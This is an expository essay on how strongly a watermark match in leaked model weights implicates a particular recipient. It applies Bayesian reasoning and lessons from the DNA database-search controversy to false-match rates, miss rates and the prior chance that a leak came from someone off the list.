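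Zhang and colleagues built the test for disputed contributions, where the main danger is a false claim. A dishonest claimant could privately try keys until one passed, which would take about 200 attempts on average at the observed false-positive rate. In a leak investigation, the developer assigns the keys, and the danger is that checking many recipients will produce a false match. Zhang and colleagues give the union bound for many candidates and argue that their low false-positive rate keeps it small. For 1,000 recipients, however, the bound is 5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

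With 1,000 recipients, the developer would have to require at least 30 of the 32 bits to match to keep η below one in a thousand, assuming each bit has an independent 50 percent chance of matching under a wrong key. Intact marks would pass, since Zhang and colleagues recovered every bit of them. But 4-bit quantization reduced some marks to 29 correct bits, and pruning 60 percent of the weights reduced one to 27, so the developer would fail to identify the source of those copies.

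A longer codeword would help much more. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues embedded 512 bits and recovered all of them. If wrong keys behave like coin tosses, the chance that one matches at least 75 percent of 512 bits is below 2 in 10²⁸. No experiment could confirm a rate that low by counting false matches, but the developer can test the coin-toss assumption by checking thousands of wrong keys against many separately damaged models and comparing the full distribution of scores with the one coin tosses would produce. Average agreement above 50 percent, or a wider spread than predicted, would reveal a problem long before any wrong key reached the threshold.

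## How much a match proves against the accused

Suppose that thorough tests have confirmed a per-comparison false-match rate (ε) of one in a thousand, and that exactly one of 1,000 recipients matches a leaked copy. The chance that this recipient is innocent can easily be 10 or even 55 percent. ε alone does not justify being 99.9 percent sure of having found the source, because it is the chance that an innocent recipient matches.

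Confusing these two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy. *Statistical Issues*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's 1996 report on DNA evidence, warns against it. *Forensic identification* (Slooten and Meester, 2012) introduces the problem with the California trial *People v. Collins*. The prosecution estimated that only one couple in 12 million would fit the eyewitnesses' description and invited the jury to consider how likely the accused couple were to be innocent. The jury convicted them, but the verdict was later overturned, essentially because of the faulty statistics.

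The posterior probability is the probability that the matched recipient is the source, given the match and everything else the developer knows. The source is the recipient whose copy leaked, but not necessarily whoever leaked it. *ZK-Trace* (2026) notes that, in its own scheme, a server that keeps the issued copies could have leaked the same file.

### Three ways to get a single match

If exactly one recipient matches, that recipient may be the source. Otherwise the match is due to chance, and the source is either another recipient, whose mark was too damaged to reach the threshold, or someone not on the list. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* divides the possible sources of a DNA trace in the same way, into the suspect, the other people in the database and everybody outside it.

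Let μ (mu) be the miss rate and *q* the probability, before anyone reads the mark, that the leak is off-list. If all N recipients are equally suspect at that stage, each has a prior probability of (1 − *q*)/N of being the source. With independent comparisons, the three explanations have these probabilities:

| Explanation | Probability of this explanation and a single match |
|---|---|
| This recipient is the source | (1 − *q*)/N × (1 − μ) × (1 − ε)^(N−1) |
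| Another recipient is the source | (1 − *q*)(N − 1)/N × μ × ε × (1 − ε)^(N−2) |
| The leak is off-list | *q* × ε × (1 − ε)^(N−1) |

Bayes' rule says that the posterior probability is the first row divided by the sum of all three. The result is simpler as odds, meaning the probability that the recipient is the source divided by the probability that they aren't. Let *h* = (1 − *q*)(1 − μ), the chance that the source is on the list and matches. When N is large and ε is small,

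$$\text{odds}\approx\frac{h}{(1-h)\,N\varepsilon}.$$

With 1,000 recipients and an ε of one in a thousand, Nε is 1. If the miss rate is 10 percent and off-list leaks are impossible, *h* is 0.9 and the odds are 9 to 1, which is a posterior probability of 90 percent.

Out of 10,000 such leaks, the source would match in 9,000. No innocent recipient matches in about 37 percent of those, which leaves about 3,310 correct single matches. In about 370 of the 1,000 leaks where the source does not match, exactly one innocent recipient does. So about one in ten single matches points to the wrong recipient.

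| Miss rate | Prior chance of an off-list leak | Posterior if ε is 1 in 1,000 | Posterior if ε is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 99.90% |
| 10% | 50% | 45% | 99.88% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 99.70% |

A higher miss rate weakens a match because the source is less likely to match and the recipients who didn't match are harder to rule out. This hardly matters when ε is one in a million, because chance matches are then so rare that almost any other explanation is more likely.

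If several recipients match, or if some were more suspect than others to begin with, the developer needs a more general formula. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic Identification*, a paper about searching DNA databases for an offender's relatives, give one. Let πᵢ be recipient *i*'s prior probability of being the source, and let *r*ᵢ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable recipient *i*'s result is if they are the source than if they are innocent. Then

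$$P(i\text{ is the source})=\frac{r_i\,\pi_i}{q+\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k\,\pi_k}.$$

Suppose the test misses the true source 10 percent of the time and falsely matches an innocent recipient with a probability ε of one in a thousand. A match is then 900 times as likely for the source as for an innocent recipient (a likelihood ratio of 900), and a non-match is about a tenth as likely (a ratio of about 0.1). If two recipients match and off-list leaks are impossible, each has a 47 percent chance of being the source, and the chance that the source is a recipient who didn't match is 5 percent.

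### A score that barely passes

The general formula also works with a recipient's exact score. In the running example, suppose damage flips 10 percent of the bits and the chance of an off-list leak is 50 percent. If the developer knows only that one recipient reached the threshold of 51, the posterior probability is 99.9 percent. If that recipient scored exactly 51, the likelihood ratio is about 8,600 and the posterior is only about 90 percent, because most sources score well above 51 at that level of damage. One more agreeing bit multiplies the likelihood ratio by nine and raises the posterior to almost 99 percent. A developer should therefore report the score as well as whether it passed.

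A low per-leak false-match rate, η, doesn't guarantee a high posterior either. At the same threshold of 51, the developer accuses an innocent recipient in fewer than 0.1 percent of leaks. But if damage has flipped 40 percent of the bits, the true source reaches the threshold even less often, in about 0.07 percent of leaks. Nearly all such leaks end without an accusation, but a single match has only about a 41 percent chance of being right, even if the source is certainly on the list.

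### The dispute over DNA database searches

In the 1990s, statisticians began to disagree about how to present a DNA match when the police had found the suspect by searching a database. A 1992 National Research Council report recommended testing additional parts of the suspect's DNA and telling the court only about those results. The council's 1996 report allowed the original match as evidence but recommended multiplying the match probability, the equivalent of ε, by the number of profiles searched.

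The argument for multiplying starts from the fact that a larger search is more likely to produce a chance match. The National Academies compare this with tossing 20 coins. All 20 come up heads about once in a million attempts, so this result would normally suggest that the coins are biased, but it is bound to happen with fair coins if the experiment is repeated often enough. The National Academies conclude that the event to assess is a match with anyone in the database, assuming the source isn't in it. Multiplying the match probability by the number of profiles gives an upper limit on the chance of this event. This is the same union bound that the Bonferroni correction uses.

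In 1999 the statistician Anders Stockmarr defended the same adjustment with a different argument, which is summarized in *The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006). The hypothesis "this person is the source" depends on the data, because nobody had singled that person out before the search. Stockmarr therefore preferred the hypothesis that the source is somewhere in the database, which could have been stated beforehand. Once exactly one person has matched, and assuming that the true source always matches, the two hypotheses are equivalent. The likelihood ratio for Stockmarr's hypothesis is 1/(Nε), so the evidence again looks N times weaker than with a single comparison.

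Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, accept that bigger searches produce more chance matches but deny that this weakens the case against the person who matched. They argue that the court is trying only that person, not everyone in the database. The evidence is that this person matches and the others don't. The others are slightly more likely not to match if this person is the source, because otherwise one of them might be. Excluding them therefore strengthens the case a little.

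As an example, take a list of 1,000 recipients that certainly includes the source, an ε of one in a thousand and a miss rate of 10 percent. If the developer tests one recipient at random and gets a match, that recipient has a 47 percent chance of being the source. If the developer then tests the other 999 and none matches, the chance rises to 90 percent. Under the multiplication rule, those 999 extra comparisons would instead make the evidence a thousand times weaker.

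Balding and Donnelly also consider a database that includes everybody on Earth. If exactly one person matches and laboratory errors are impossible, that person must be the source, even though the search was certain to find somebody. The 1996 report concedes this and says the analysis must account for it if the database covers a large part of the population. Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, object that the report doesn't explain how to do so, and that its rule would then have to be set aside.

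They also answer the coin analogy. Suppose somebody drops a biased coin into a piggy bank, and a tester takes out a handful of coins and tosses each 20 times. One lands heads every time and the others about half the time. The ordinary results from the other coins make it slightly more likely that the coin that always landed heads is the biased one.

Donnelly and Friedman answer Stockmarr's objection by arguing that everyone who could have left the trace was a suspect before the search, although each had a tiny prior probability. That prior already accounts for the lack of earlier suspicion, so there is no need to reduce the likelihood ratio as well.

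### Different likelihood ratios, the same answer

Both sides' calculations are correct. In one example, there are 1,000 recipients, ε is one in a million, the prior chance of an off-list leak is 50 percent and, as in the DNA debate, there are no misses.

| | "The source is on the list" | "This recipient is the source" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,999 |
| Likelihood ratio of the single match | 1,000 | 1,999,000 |
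| Posterior odds | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

Posterior odds are prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Stockmarr's hypothesis has a much higher prior and a much lower likelihood ratio, and the differences cancel exactly. Donnelly and Friedman say that the 1996 report gave "the right answer to the wrong question". Their practical worry is that jurors would apply the reduced likelihood ratio to the defendant, whose prior odds are already low. This would count the length of the list against the evidence twice. In the table, somebody who made this mistake would multiply 1,000 by 1/1,999 and conclude that the recipient has a 33 percent chance of being the source instead of 99.9 percent.

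A single match can make it less likely that the source is on the list, yet more likely that the matched recipient is the source. Suppose the list has 2,000 recipients, ε is one in a thousand, and the other assumptions are unchanged. The developer would expect about two innocent matches, so finding only one match in total lowers the probability that the source is on the list from 50 to 33 percent. But it raises the matched recipient's own probability of being the source from 0.025 to 33 percent.

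### Which calculation a developer needs

A developer choosing a threshold doesn't yet know who will match. The risk of accusing somebody innocent grows with every recipient on the list, so multiplying ε by N is right at that stage. Once a particular recipient has matched, the developer needs the posterior probability that this recipient is the source of the leak. Multiplying ε by N doesn't give that probability, because it leaves out the miss rate and the prior chance of an off-list leak.

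Storvik and Egeland explain the difference in terms of error rates. A developer can measure false accusations as a share of all leaks or as a share of accusations. Suppose ε is one in a thousand, the miss rate is 10 percent, the chance that a leak came from off the list is 50 percent, and the developer accuses a recipient only if nobody else matches. The developer then makes a false accusation in 20 percent of all leaks, but 55 percent of the accusations are false. The first figure is always lower because its total also counts the leaks where the developer accuses nobody. The error rate among accusations should matter to an accused recipient because, as Storvik and Egeland show for their simplified case, it equals the Bayesian probability that the accused is innocent.

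Slooten and Meester calculate how often, over many searches, a single match is the true source. If the test never misses the source, doubling the length of the list raises that rate only if it more than doubles the odds that the source is on the list. If those odds were even before, the source must have a more than two-thirds chance of being on the longer list. A developer who adds many unlikely sources will mostly add chance matches. But if an original recipient matches and none of the new names does, the case against that recipient becomes stronger, because the search has eliminated more alternatives.

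### Where leaked weights differ from DNA

DNA databases usually cover a small part of the population, so excluding everyone else in the database adds little to the case against a suspect. A developer's list may include nearly every possible source, so excluding the other recipients can add much more. Suppose the prior chance that the source is not on the list is 1 percent. With 1,000 recipients, an ε of one in a million and no misses, a single match gives odds of 99,000 to 1 that the matched recipient is the source.

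But the test can fail to match leaked weights to their true source, a problem that got little attention in the DNA debate. Balding and Donnelly assume in their appendix that a true source always matches, and they admit that this is the more doubtful of their two assumptions. It is often false for a damaged model. A miss rate of 10 percent reduces the odds in this example from 99,000 to 1 to about 8,200 to 1, and 40 percent reduces them to about 1,500 to 1. The odds fall because a recipient who doesn't match could still be the source, so the test hasn't fully excluded the other 999.

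A developer who drew the codewords by fair coin tosses knows their probabilities exactly, whereas forensic scientists must estimate how common a DNA profile is from samples. The National Academies put the uncertainty in those estimates at about a factor of ten in either direction. The developer also doesn't have to account for inheritance, which tends to give relatives and members of the same population similar DNA profiles. *The rarity of DNA profiles* (2007) discusses a match found among 65,000 profiles in Arizona. The match seems less surprising given that the database contains over two billion pairs of profiles, but a full analysis also has to account for family and population membership.

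This advantage disappears if something in the model makes it more likely to match one innocent recipient's codeword. The developer then has to use that recipient's own false-match rate. Suppose that rate is one in ten for the matched recipient and one in a million for everyone else. Even if the source is certainly on the list and the miss rate is only 10 percent, a single match means that recipient has only an 8 percent chance of being the source.

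### Adding access logs and other evidence

The prior probabilities needn't be equal, and a developer often has evidence about the recipients besides their codewords. Server logs may record who downloaded the model, and a recipient's own logs may record who copied it elsewhere. If this evidence is independent of the match given who the source is, the developer can multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio.

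In the case where a single match gives a posterior probability of 45 percent, suppose logs also show that the matched recipient uploaded a file of the right size to an outside server the day before the leak. If such an upload is 50 times as likely for the source as for an innocent recipient, the posterior probability rises to about 98 percent. If the logs instead show no sign that anybody ever opened the file the recipient was sent, and that is 50 times as likely for an innocent recipient as for the source, the probability falls to under 2 percent.

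A developer may also start with a suspect and read the mark only to check that suspicion. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes this test, which compares the mark with one claimed user's, from a search among all users. If other evidence already gives a recipient a 10 percent chance of being the source, a match with an ε of one in a thousand and a miss rate of 10 percent raises that chance to 99 percent, without checking the rest of the list. The same match is weak evidence after a blind search because the recipient's prior probability is much lower.

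The order in which the developer finds the evidence makes no difference in principle. Balding and Donnelly describe two cases with the same weak eyewitness testimony and the same DNA match, except that the police find the witness first in one case and the match first in the other. Both juries hear identical evidence, so they have no reason to reach different conclusions.

In practice, however, knowing about the match can influence the search for other evidence. Donnelly and Friedman warn that investigators and witnesses may try to confirm that they have found the culprit. A developer who examines only the matched recipient's logs will probably find something odd, but can't judge how much it proves without knowing how often innocent recipients' logs contain something similar. The safest way to find out is to have someone examine a sample of recipients' logs by the same standard, without knowing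 which recipient matched.

Evidence can also point away from the person who matches. In the English rape case *Regina v. Adams*, which Donnelly and Friedman cite, almost the only evidence against Adams was a DNA match and the fact that he lived and worked in the area. The victim didn't pick him out of a line-up. She had described a man in his early twenties, but she thought Adams looked to be in his forties. His girlfriend also gave him an alibi. The evidence in his favor lowers the odds of guilt before the DNA match is counted, though it doesn't weaken the match itself.

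*LiteGuard* (2026), a method for detecting pirated models, treats a match as preliminary evidence that should lead to further tests and, if necessary, a decision by a third party. For serious uses of behavioural fingerprints, *DistDNA* calls for supporting documents or evidence from the weights. But reading the same codeword again by another method isn't independent evidence, because if an innocent recipient's codeword happens to resemble the source's, both readings can point to the same wrong recipient. A second codeword, drawn independently and stored elsewhere in the weights, would be much better evidence.

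The developer may not be the right party to estimate the chance of an off-list leak, since admitting that someone could have stolen an unmarked file means admitting to poor security. The National Academies recommend that experts who use Bayes' theorem in court present posterior probabilities for a range of priors, and a developer could do the same. With 1,000 recipients, a miss rate of 10 percent and an ε of one in a million, a single match gives a posterior probability above 99 percent as long as the prior chance of an off-list leak is below about 90 percent. At an ε of one in a thousand, the posterior can't exceed 90 percent without other evidence, even if everyone agrees the source is on the list.
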